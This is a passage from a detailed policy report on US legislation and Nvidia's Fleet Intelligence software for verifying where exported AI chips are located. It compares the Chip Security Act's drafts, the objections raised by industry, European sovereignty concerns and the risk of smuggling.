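| 3 | EU ownership and control, and generally EU citizens as staff, with some exceptions | Doubtful, unless the Commission recognises the United States |
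| 4 | Sensitive data only in the EU, no third-country control, effective control of critical software | Unlikely |

All public bodies would have to use at least level 1, but the Commission estimates that only 1% of public services are sensitive enough for level 4, the strictest, Jahangir reports. The Commission, the Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the proposal. Private companies would not have to follow it, but Wilson Sonsini expects it to become a wider reference point for judging a service's "sovereignty", including its hardware supply chain and exposure to foreign law (*European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud*, 2026).

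Leaving the location data with the exporters, as the bill's supporters propose, would not remove that exposure. Kellerman points out in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the US government could subpoena the data. A privacy agreement would not be enough either. The Commission says the EU–US framework for transferring personal data does not resolve its sovereignty concerns, because they extend to "operational autonomy".

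American chipmakers could also lose sales in public tenders because of distrust. Authorities would have to give credit to bidders that use hardware designed or made in the EU, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). That would not hurt Nvidia much while all bidders depend on American accelerators, but it would once a European chip was good enough to use.

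### The F-35 comparison

CSIS offers a precedent from defence. It reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland backed away from or reconsidered purchases of the F-35, an American fighter jet, because of rising costs, a wish for strategic autonomy and US control through embedded software.

The best-known fear was that the US military could disable the jet with a secret kill switch. Kellerman writes that no such switch exists, but he quotes a Wired article by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on a subtler form of control. The jet needs constant maintenance, software updates, and intelligence feeds for mapping and targeting. A former US defence official told them that all of this "flows back through the United States" and that Washington can cut it off. The US could therefore make an ally's jets much less useful without sending them a command.

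The F-35 comparison helps the industry's case in one way. Denying that the jet has a kill switch did not end buyers' worries, because they had good reason to worry about depending on American support. Nvidia could face the same problem, since its customers already rely on it for signed firmware and driver updates.

But a GPU depends much less on its maker than a fighter jet does. An owner who loses contact with Nvidia misses security fixes and new features, but the chip keeps computing. That remains true if the chip sends check-ins. A chip that stopped working unless someone renewed its licence would be much more like the F-35, and buyers would have a stronger reason to refuse it.

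The purchasing decisions are weak evidence about the effect of software control alone. CSIS lists three reasons for three countries but doesn't say how much each reason mattered to each government. Many Western allies use the F-35 despite the same dependence. A country that turns down the F-35 can also buy a European fighter, while the buyer of an AI chip has no equally good substitute.

### Where a buyer who refuses could go

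Buyers could not avoid the bill's requirements by switching to another American company, because it applies to categories of advanced chips and would cover AMD's and Intel's as well as Nvidia's. ITI expects Chinese suppliers to benefit, while CSIS thinks chipmakers in Europe and Israel could present themselves as neutral.

Europe is far from able to fill the gap. It makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors, counting all kinds of chips. In 2023 the EU set a target of 20% by 2030, but Kellerman cites an estimate that it will reach only 11.7%. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it sells most of them to manufacturers abroad. Jahangir reports that the Commission puts the investment needed in semiconductors at €120 billion and acknowledges that Europe lacks enough risk capital.

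China makes its own AI chips but probably has few to spare for export. Its government has told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, but Chinese companies still bought American H200s when they could. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which suggests that Chinese factories could not supply enough. Flynn told senators that China also uses chipmaking machines from US allies to produce AI chips. A foreign buyer who switched to Chinese chips would therefore depend on a supply that Washington is also trying to restrict.

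Flynn mentions the success of Chinese AI models, but this is a poor guide to demand for Chinese chips because customers can run Chinese models on American hardware. A "tracking-free" label would not settle whether buyers can trust a Chinese chip, because the chip would also need firmware from a company that answers to its own government. TechNet concedes that allies still have strong security concerns about Chinese technology.

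The industry's forecast is most plausible for poorer countries that need only modest computing power, have friendly relations with Beijing and find American export licences hard to get. Such a country might accept a slower chip in exchange for a lower price and fewer conditions. The forecast is also more plausible over ten years than over two, since Chinese and European chips will improve. CSIS notes that foreign firms cited privacy and sovereignty to sell alternatives to the Clipper chip. The accuracy of the forecast will depend on whether AI chips ever become as easy to replace.

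### Buyers who accept tracking

For now, some companies would rather accept tracking than wait for GPUs. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved. "By all means, we're going to do it," said Richard Rudometkin, its vice president of global sales.

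Rudometkin was more worried about the licensing rules. He feared they would end up "vilifying an entire region", and he complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He also said he would support the extra work if it got products to the right people.

His answer shows why the industry's forecast may not fit these buyers. The forecast is based on a choice between a tracked American chip and an untracked one that is just as easy to buy. In Southeast Asia, the choice may instead be between a tracked chip and a long wait for a licence. Official partners also get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware, so a cloud company that refuses tracking could lose that priority.

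Companies may also want a way to prove that they have done nothing wrong. In November 2026 YTL Power, whose data-centre business is an Nvidia cloud partner in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value, about 5.5 billion ringgit, within days as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. An operator that could show where each of its chips was would be better able to answer its investors and lenders.

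Rudometkin is one reseller, and he speaks for an American company. The cloud providers that buy from such companies would have to install the software and explain it to their own customers. He also spoke on the day Nvidia announced its worldwide requirement, before those customers had much chance to react.

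## How did the objections change the proposed US law?

The objections led the drafters of the Chip Security Act to give companies more time and more ways to comply, and to list things the law would not oblige the government to demand. Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the House bill when Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to the record of the U.S. House of Representatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised bill 42 to 0 ten months later.

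### The drafts compared

AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the bill as introduced in *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). The drafters' first revision is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025. An ANS, or "amendment in the nature of a substitute", replaces a bill's whole text. The committee approved a substitute on 26 March 2026. Rehman quotes that substitute's central clauses, and the table's entries for its reporting duty and exclusions come from CAIS Action Fund's account of the bill.

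Huizenga then rewrote the measure as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. He produced one version on 17 June 2026 and another, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), on 28 June.

| Version | What must be verified | By when | Who must report | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill as introduced, May 2025 | The chip's location | 180 days after enactment | Licence holders with credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Nothing |
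| Draft substitute, 15 July 2025 | The chip's location, through signals, audits or company certificates | One year | The same | Any instruction to require a kill switch, geofencing or hardware-based location checks; contract manufacturers; chips not marketed for AI data centres |
| Committee text, 26 March 2026 | "Reliable verification" as far as practicable, with audits allowed | One year | Exporters with credible evidence of diversion or tampering | Any reading that requires a kill switch or geofencing |
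| Huizenga's amendment, 28 June 2026 | Whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern" | Study in 210 days, proposed rule in 270 days, final rule in one year | Whoever the final rule names, if it contains a reporting duty (the 17 June text made that duty compulsory) | As in July 2025, but with "physical changes to hardware" in place of hardware-based checks; also chips inside the United States |

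### From location to diversion

A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that the Commerce Secretary names. The June 2026 text therefore requires less than the original bill of May 2025. The original bill would have required a licence holder to report a chip that was anywhere other than the place named in the licence application, whereas under the June text the mechanism only has to show that the chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

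The narrower question is easier to answer with signals. A ping may show only that a chip is within 2,000 km of Kuala Lumpur, which is too imprecise to find the right data centre in Malaysia but enough to rule out Beijing. For a chip in northern Vietnam, the verifier would need a landmark server nearby because the Chinese border is so close.

It also misses more smuggling. Smugglers usually send chips through a third country, and a chip that went from its licensed owner in Singapore to a shell company in Malaysia would still get a clean result. The original bill would have required a licence holder who learned of that transfer to report it. The Secretary could catch some of these transfers by naming transit countries as destinations of concern, though their governments would surely protest.

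### No instruction to require a kill switch

The July 2025 draft added a rule of construction, a clause that limits how officials and courts can interpret a law. Under the June 2026 wording, nothing in the measure "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

Because the clause uses the word "direct", it establishes only that the law does not require the Commerce Department to order a kill switch. It does not forbid the department from ordering one. Another clause preserves every power the department already has under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control law. A chipmaker that thought the department had gone too far would also find it hard to sue, because the amendment adopts a section of the 2018 law that exempts export rules from most ordinary court review.

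Even so, a kill switch would fit badly under the measure's main requirement, which is for a verification mechanism, because a shutdown command doesn't verify anything. It would fit better under the second stage, in which the Secretary would have to assess possible improvements to the mechanisms within two years of enactment and could then require them. The bill as introduced listed two kinds of improvement for study that alarmed the industry: checking what a chip is computing, and changing the functions of illegally acquired chips.

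Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August 2025, contains neither. Flynn described a version in March 2026 that included workload verification, but the text of 28 June omits it again. It still contains a general instruction to examine any other method that the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which could cover almost anything, including a lock. The drafters also weakened the second stage. Under the 2025 text, the Secretary "shall" require any improvement judged appropriate, but under the June 2026 text, the Secretary "may" do so.

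The July 2025 draft excluded any mandate for a "hardware-based" location mechanism. Read strictly, that might have ruled out check-ins signed with a secret key inside the chip, since the key is part of the hardware. The June 2026 wording excludes only mechanisms that need "physical changes to hardware", so the department could require software that uses the keys already in Nvidia's chips. Under this wording, manufacturers would add better tamper protection to later chips only by choice or if a new law required it.

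The drafters also qualified the security promise. Under the 2025 text, the law could not be read as directing any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. In June 2026 they changed this to "meaningfully undermine". The new standard is more realistic, because all new software adds some risk, but it gives the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and other critics less protection.

### Audits in place of signals

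The bill as introduced defined a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include physical security, but it still required location verification for every chip. Later versions list acceptable methods. The June 2026 version accepts periodic on-site audits or inventories, periodic attestations by a company that controls the chips, pings from a trusted landmark server, and any other method that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted.

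Of the three methods the text names, only pings produce check-ins. A government that accepted audits everywhere would have no tamper monitoring between visits. With annual audits, a chip removed the day after a visit could be missing for almost a year before anyone noticed, whereas a weekly check-in would reveal the loss within days. The text describes audits as "periodic" but sets no interval.

Under the attestation route, a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, must verifiably certify that it keeps continuous control over the chips and their operation, repair and disposal. The July 2025 draft mentioned only control and operation. Repair and disposal matter because they give a chip a plausible reason to leave a data centre and never return.

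The June text also lets the Secretary accept attestations from other entities that he judges reliable. But the conditions about control refer only to US-headquartered companies, so it is unclear what a foreign company would have to prove.

The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and parties. For example, the department could accept an American cloud company's word about its data centre in Ireland and require pings from a small operator in Malaysia. This addresses SIA's complaint about "blanket mandates" and would focus monitoring where smuggling is most likely. It would also strengthen the complaint of Rudometkin, the reseller who feared that US rules would vilify a whole region.

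### The duty to report failed checks

The most important change for tamper monitoring was to a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. The final rule "includes" this duty in the 17 June text, but "may include" it in the 28 June text.

The double negative in the June wording makes the reporting duty broad. Under the 2025 drafts, a licence holder had to report only after obtaining "credible information" that something was wrong, so BIS might never hear about a chip that stopped responding. Under the June wording, a chip fails the check if it cannot be shown to be outside China, whatever the cause, so a chip that stops responding must be reported. The duty also covers evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable, spoof or get around the mechanism, so it would apply if an owner blocked the reporting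 software.

Such a duty could flood BIS with reports, nearly all of them about honest customers with power cuts or slow networks. The text allows for this by requiring the rule to give people "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due. The usefulness of the reports would depend on the length of that grace period. A few days would be enough to resolve most network faults, but a few months would give a smuggler time to move the chips and close the company that imported them.

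Huizenga made the duty optional, which left all of this to the Commerce Department. The 28 June text also omits the earlier duty to report credible information. If the department did not add a reporting duty, a chipmaker's server could record thousands of missed check-ins, and the measure itself would not require the company to tell anyone.

The department would have another way to get the data. The Secretary may keep a record of every covered chip with its location and current user. In the 2025 drafts, only licence holders had to supply information for it. The drafters seem to have been unsure what this meant, since the August 2025 text contains a bracketed query about what record the law requires. By June 2026, the proposal would let the Secretary demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting a chip. The government's power to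 ask for information therefore grew as the automatic reporting duty weakened. That power helps an investigator who already suspects a company, but it is less useful for noticing a theft that nobody suspects.

### A waiver and foreign privacy laws

The July 2025 draft introduced a waiver for cases in which foreign chips undercut American ones. The Secretary first had to issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. He could waive the location requirements only if that failed, and only after giving Congress seven days' notice.

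The June 2026 waiver has three conditions, and the Secretary has to find that all of them hold:

- The mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
- They are inconsistent with US national-security interests.
- Every other power under the 2018 law has failed to deal with the volume of competing foreign chips that escape the requirement.

Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions would be hard to meet honestly today because Chinese and European makers have few advanced chips to export. An administration that wanted to help Nvidia might still claim to have met them. Because ordinary court review is limited, any challenge would probably have to come from Congress.

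The allowance for foreign data laws is weaker. When the department proposes its rules, it must explain how they can apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, "providing flexibility" where those laws call for new approaches. This requires the department to find a solution but does not create an exemption. For example, the department might let a server inside the country check the pings and send only a pass or a fail abroad, or it might accept audits there. Neither method would satisfy a government that objected to American supervision itself, because an American agency would still decide what counted as a pass.

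### Which changes came from the objections?

The clearest documented link between the objections and the changes is Huizenga's statement, when the committee approved the bill, that it "benefits from both the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback" (quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). He did not name a company or a clause. The June text also directs the Secretary to "address industry feedback" when assessing improvements, which shows that the drafters had companies' complaints in mind but not which complaints led to which wording. The matches in this table are therefore inferences from content and dates.

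| Change | Objection it matches | When the change appeared |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to require a kill switch or geofencing | Nvidia's argument that remote shutdown would help hackers | July 2025, three weeks before Nvidia's blog post |
| Audits and company certificates allowed | The associations' point that many data centres are offline | July 2025, six days before their letter |
| One year instead of 180 days, and no hardware mandate | Redesigning a chip takes two to three years | July 2025 |
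| Competitiveness waiver | Forecasts of lost foreign sales | July 2025, rewritten by June 2026 |
| Study of feasibility and cost before the rule | The associations' request for a study first | Between August 2025 and June 2026 |
| Flexibility for data-localisation laws | TechNet's warning about strict local data rules | Between August 2025 and June 2026 |
| Reporting duty made optional | The associations' complaint about reporting burdens | Between 17 and 28 June 2026 |

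The main concessions were already in the draft of 15 July 2025, before the trade associations' letter, the Chinese summons and Nvidia's blog post, so those public objections cannot have prompted them. In particular, the summons cannot have produced the kill-switch clause. Companies may have made the same arguments privately in the two months after the bill appeared, which would be normal for legislation of this kind. The drafters may also have foreseen them.

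The later changes match the public objections better. The June text requires a study of costs and feasibility before the rule, much as the associations had asked, and the Secretary could assign it to NIST, part of the Commerce Department. But the study could take at most 210 days, and the department would then have only 60 days to propose its rules. The text also still makes a mandate the default instead of a last resort.

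The June text also sets its deadlines in an odd order. Every version tells the department to estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale, which is the evidence the public debate most lacks. In the June text, that estimate is part of the second-stage assessment, due two years after enactment, but the final rule is due after one. Exporters could therefore spend a year complying with the system before the government had to say what it would cost smugglers to defeat it.

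The switch from "includes" to "may include" is the least explained concession. It matches the associations' complaint, and ITI's Flynn had testified against the chip bills in the Senate on 11 June. But the Commerce Department also had a reason to want a choice, since BIS would have to process the reports, so the timing alone cannot show who asked for the change.

### Objections that survived the new text

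The concessions did not end the opposition. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece of 17 November by a congressman who voted for the 1998 defence bill, urged Congress to keep the Chip Security Act and two companion bills out of the annual defence bill: the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips.

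He still relied on SIA's claim, made before the committee vote and the June amendments, that the required mechanisms are untested and may be infeasible. That may be true of pings on a global scale, but not of on-site audits, which already exist and have been tested.

His historical argument is stronger. The 1998 bill put commercial satellites under ITAR, the export rules that cover missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and selling them as "ITAR-free". This is evidence for the forecast that rivals will advertise "tracking-free" chips, because the export rule pushed buyers towards suppliers who avoided it.

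But the 1998 rules required permission for the exports themselves, whereas the Chip Security Act would add a check to sales that US export controls already cover. The comparison therefore fits the other two bills better. Satellite buyers also had other suppliers. Townhall argues that AI chip buyers do too, noting that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those chips went to Chinese customers, whom Beijing was steering towards domestic suppliers. The increase is evidence that Huawei can make more chips, but not that a cloud company in Malaysia could buy them.

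### Where the bill stands in December 2026

By 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not passed either chamber in its final form. The House approved its version of the defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but a Senate vote to open debate had failed on 14 July. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and both companion bills in November. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker when Democrats take over the House on 3 January, promised to work to keep them in the final text. The Trump administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers without endorsing them.

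According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing at which senators questioned Huang. Eastland's anonymous sources said that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes". They expected the full defence package within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it.

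Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Inclusion in that bill is therefore a strong sign that a provision will become law, though it can still be dropped late. In 2025 a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and backed by the White House removed a different chip bill from the package. This time the three bills are still in the package after the stage when an administration usually presses for final changes.

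The final wording matters because "minimal changes" could refer to a Senate text that differs from Huizenga's, and press descriptions of the requirement differ. The Standard describes a duty on chipmakers to track their processors and notify the government when they suspect diversion, which resembles the 2025 bill. Eastland describes a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" to prevent diversion to countries of concern, which resembles the June amendment. Her account is probably the better guide because it is later and comes from people close to the negotiations. Neither account makes clear whether reporting failed checks would be compulsory.

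If the president signed the package in late December and it kept Huizenga's timetable, the study would be due in July 2027 and the proposed rules in September. Companies would face no new obligation under the measure until the final rule at the end of 2027.

### Foster's licensing bill

Representative Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that is stricter than the Chip Security Act. According to Infobae's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review, the Act would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster's bill would require operators of advanced processors to have a licence, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

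The reported plan leaves the design open. "Connecting" could mean joining a network or starting work, and Foster is not reported to have said who would issue the licences, how long they would last or what would happen to chips already abroad. The scheme's danger would depend on these choices. Long licences would protect honest owners from a failure at the issuer, but they would also let diverted chips keep running until the licences expired.

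With an offline licence of the kind RAND has proposed, the issuer would also not learn where a chip was or whether anyone had altered it. The government would still need check-ins or inspections to notice diversion before a licence expired.

Foster's plan would require chips to work only with permission, a limit on functionality that the Chip Security Act was carefully written not to require. The plan gives the industry its best evidence that location checks may lead to something more intrusive, and it weakens the assurance that American lawmakers can offer foreign buyers.

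His prospects are better than they were in 2025. He will be in the House majority from January, and he told his interviewer that the scandal over Huang had increased his colleagues' support for chip security. But the 42 to 0 vote was for a bill whose supporters could deny that it contained a kill switch. Supporters of a licensing bill would not have that defence, and Nvidia's strongest argument would apply directly to the bill.

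## Why does Nvidia now require some customers to use a tracking tool?

While Congress was settling the text of the Chip Security Act, Nvidia began to require something similar from some of its foreign customers. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that it had presented as optional a year earlier. Nvidia started with cloud companies in Southeast Asia, most likely because of smuggling through the region. It extended the rule to the rest of the world less than four weeks later, probably because congressional hearings were approaching.

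### What the customer installs

Fleet Intelligence consists of an agent, which runs on the customer's servers, and a service, which Nvidia hosts, as NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* page explains. NVIDIA (2026) has published the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may read, change and reuse it. Monitoring a server works like this:

1. The operator installs the agent from a Linux software package, or through Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers.
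2. The operator creates an enrolment token on Nvidia's website and runs a command that exchanges the token for login credentials. The agent uses these credentials for every later report, according to NVIDIA's *Usage* page. The server should appear on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes.
3. The agent reads the condition of the server and its GPUs, including power, temperature, workload level, errors and software versions, and sends the readings to Nvidia's service.
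4. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the agent also obtains signed measurements of the GPU's firmware. It passes them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail.
5. The service stores the results and displays them to the operator, who can download reports.

Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it collects data about the machine but doesn't change its settings. Customers can check this in the published code. However, Nvidia's instructions start the agent with administrator rights, so an intruder who took it over could do more than collect data. On an ordinary server, other machines can't read the agent's local data unless the operator opens it to the network. This default guards against the mistake that let Lava find 12,000 GPUs through exposed monitoring pages.

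The agent sends three streams of data. NVIDIA's *Configuration* page gives the default intervals and the settings that an operator can change.

| Data | Default interval | Range the operator can set | Can the operator turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings, errors and health checks | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours | Yes, each kind separately |
| Inventory of the machine, its GPUs and its software | 1 hour | 5 minutes or longer | Yes |
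| Signed attestation evidence | 24 hours | 5 minutes or longer | Yes |

The service also marks each server as online, offline or unknown and records when its agent last reported. A chart shows the share of machines online over the previous ten days. Operators can have the service remove machines that have been offline for a chosen period, but this option is off by default. Removed machines still appear in inventory reports, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. Nvidia presents these features as maintenance aids, but an investigator could use the same records to see when a server went missing.

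Fleet Intelligence provides weaker evidence about older chips. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* instructions, it works with Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 but can't attest them. Nvidia later added support for the still older A100, which Fleet Intelligence also can't attest. For all these chips, the identity in Nvidia's records comes from software on the server and isn't signed by the GPU.

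### Where the location comes from

According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters, Nvidia's delay-based location estimate is about as accurate as IP geolocation, which looks up a network address in a database of where addresses are used. That is usually accurate enough to identify the country, but it may not identify the building.

Nvidia's public documents are less clear about the method. *Get inventory report*, a technical page for programmers, lists fields for each server's city, region, country, latitude, longitude and public network address, but doesn't explain how the service fills in the location. The *Configuration* page has no setting for timing measurements, though Nvidia could take them on its own servers without such a setting.

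Some of the location data comes from the customer. Operators group their servers into "compute zones", each meant to represent a data centre or region. They name the zone when they set up the agent and can edit its GPS coordinates on the dashboard, according to NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging*. The release notes list the zone's location and the server's location as separate fields, so Nvidia may estimate the server's location even where the customer declares the zone's. An inspector would need to know which location a report contained, because coordinates supplied by the customer add little to the address on its export papers.

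The coordinates in Nvidia's sample record have four decimal places, which corresponds to a distance of about 11 metres. Neither an address lookup nor a delay measurement can come close to that accuracy, so the number of decimal places doesn't show how accurate the location is.

Operators can also send the agent's traffic through a proxy, as many data centres do for security. A location based on the network address could then be wrong even if the operator did not intend to deceive anyone.

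### What Nvidia receives

Press accounts differ on whether Nvidia can see where its chips are. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported in November 2026 that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can see when its chips appear in regions where they are not allowed.

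According to Nvidia's documents, the company receives no data from a GPU unless its owner installs the agent and enrols it. NVIDIA's *Architecture* page lists sending data to a remote server as optional, and the agent can write its readings to local files instead. Unenrolling deletes the credentials and stops the reports.

Once an operator enrols a server, all three streams are on by default. Nvidia's service then holds the server's serial numbers, network addresses, software versions and workload levels, and normally a location. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* page also includes fields for the server's disks, its network cards and the time it last started. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

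An operator can turn off the inventory stream, which cuts off much of this record. But Nvidia could still roughly guess the location of an enrolled machine that didn't use a proxy, because any server that receives a message over the internet also receives the network address it came from.

The documents don't specify who at Nvidia may look at a customer's records, or for what purpose. In its first post about the software, in December 2025, Nvidia called the data "customer managed". In May 2026 it added that the service would gather anonymous signals about faults from all users, to help predict failures. Nvidia therefore uses some of the data for its own purposes, but none of these documents specifies whether its export-compliance staff are allowed to search customers' locations. Jacobs is right about what Nvidia's servers could reveal, but it is unknown whether the company routinely checks.

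### What US authorities receive

The US government does not appear to receive any of this data automatically. Neither Nvidia's documents nor the press accounts describe a data link between Fleet Intelligence and BIS. CBS News describes the tool as a way to verify which chips a cloud provider has, and where, for Commerce Department audits. TecnoAndroid (2026) writes that customers use it during BIS checks to show what equipment they have and where it is. TechRadar instead reports that Nvidia does the verifying during BIS inspections.

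The design of the reports fits the accounts in which the customer supplies the evidence. Nvidia's *Reports* page explains how an operator can download an inventory cryptographically signed by Nvidia, and recommends these files for regulatory compliance and audits. Anyone with Nvidia's public key and a free program can check the signature. If the check fails, Nvidia advises asking the customer for a new copy before concluding that the report is forged, which makes sense only if customers hand over the reports. Nvidia might still help BIS during an inspection, so TechRadar's version could also be partly right.

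The signature proves that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the location is correct or that the operator enrolled every server it owns. The operator chooses the period and the groups of servers that a report covers. An inspector would therefore have to ask for a report on the whole fleet and compare its serial numbers with the export records.

Even so, the reports would fill a gap in BIS's records, which don't show what is in the racks today. A signed inventory lists the machines that have been reporting and, for newer chips, includes the result of the latest attestation.

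BIS might also ask Nvidia for the data directly. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would let the Commerce Secretary demand information from chipmakers for a register of covered chips, so the present arrangement could change even if the software stayed the same.

### From optional to required

Nvidia demonstrated the location feature privately before Reuters revealed it on 9 December 2025. In a post that month, Nvidia described the software as "opt-in" and "customer-installed" and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It promoted the product as a way to keep GPUs running and save power. Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling because an operator could decline to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* added that Nvidia could not switch off a smuggled chip even if it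 found one, though it could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there.

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free on 11 May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Lambda and IREN, two companies that rent out GPUs, had tried it early and given feedback. The announcement still didn't mention smuggling or export controls. In a later release, Nvidia added the signed reports, which are more useful to an auditor than to an engineer looking for an overheating GPU.

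The software first became compulsory for some companies in Southeast Asia. On 6 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that new cloud providers there had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The report did not make clear whether existing partners would also have to enrol. Elsewhere the software remained voluntary.

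The announcement of 30 November went further and covered non-US neoclouds in general. Martin reports that Nvidia now called Fleet Intelligence a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of customers' products for US export compliance. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products were still where they were allowed to be. These visits don't depend on the agent, so they could reveal servers that an operator had never enrolled.

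Nvidia said the tool already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Reports of the figure don't break it down by country or type of customer, so it is unclear how many of the GPUs belong to the neoclouds that the rule targets. For comparison, Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service.

The announcement also left out important terms. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit. TechRadar found no enforcement procedures or penalties for noncompliance. It is also unclear from the press accounts whether the rule covers GPUs that a neocloud already owns, or which of the agent's settings an operator must leave on. The settings could matter a great deal, because an operator that turned off the inventory and attestation streams would still have "used" Fleet Intelligence, but an auditor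 would learn very little from it.

### The pressure on Nvidia

By November 2026 Nvidia could no longer treat smuggling as a minor problem. In March US prosecutors had alleged that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Exame reports that, according to the prosecutors, the servers went from the United States through Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China in unmarked boxes, and about $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. This is the case in which the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

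Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, was another embarrassment for Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, linked it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. American and Singaporean authorities had been investigating it for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang called Nvidia's dealings with it "completely normal" and said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there, but the public has only his word for that. A signed inventory would have given investigators a record to check, though only for the servers Megaspeed chose to enrol.

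Nvidia was also tightening other rules. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had halved its list of pre-approved Asian buyers and wanted non-Chinese customers to make up at least 51% of each cloud provider's business. These steps make it less likely that Nvidia adopted the tracking rule only to impress Congress. They also suggest that it did not expect tracking alone to solve the problem, since a GPU in an approved location can still serve a Chinese customer remotely.

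Congress was pressing Nvidia at the same time. The Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the defence bill, and a company that already runs its own tracking system can argue that the law should accept that system. Huizenga's text would allow any method that the Secretary finds reliable enough, so Fleet Intelligence might qualify. But Nvidia did not publicly back the bill when it announced the rule. CBS News reports that Nvidia supported legislation to give the new remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, but mentions no support for the Chip Security Act.

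The announcement came one day before Huang was due to answer questions behind closed doors in the House. Tim Teter, who runs Nvidia's legal affairs, was due there the day after Huang, and Huang was to testify publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. TecnoAndroid says the timing was deliberate, which seems right, since Huang could tell lawmakers that Nvidia was already acting.

But the hearings are a weaker explanation for Nvidia's Southeast Asia requirement. Bloomberg reported it on 6 November, before Huang briefly left the company and 11 days before the Commerce Department announced its limits on shipments to the region. Nvidia may have known that new rules were coming. Still, the region matches the smuggling routes in the court cases, which suggests that those cases prompted the first requirement and that Congress mainly affected how fast and how far Nvidia extended it.

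### Does the requirement fit Nvidia's earlier position?

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's security chief, rejected kill switches, backdoors and spyware, but accepted monitoring software that customers know about and choose to use. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with most of that position. The published agent cannot disable a GPU or change its settings, and no one has reported a hidden function in it. Customers have to install the agent themselves, so it can hardly be secret from them. Operators also install updates themselves, and their dashboard shows when a newer version is available.

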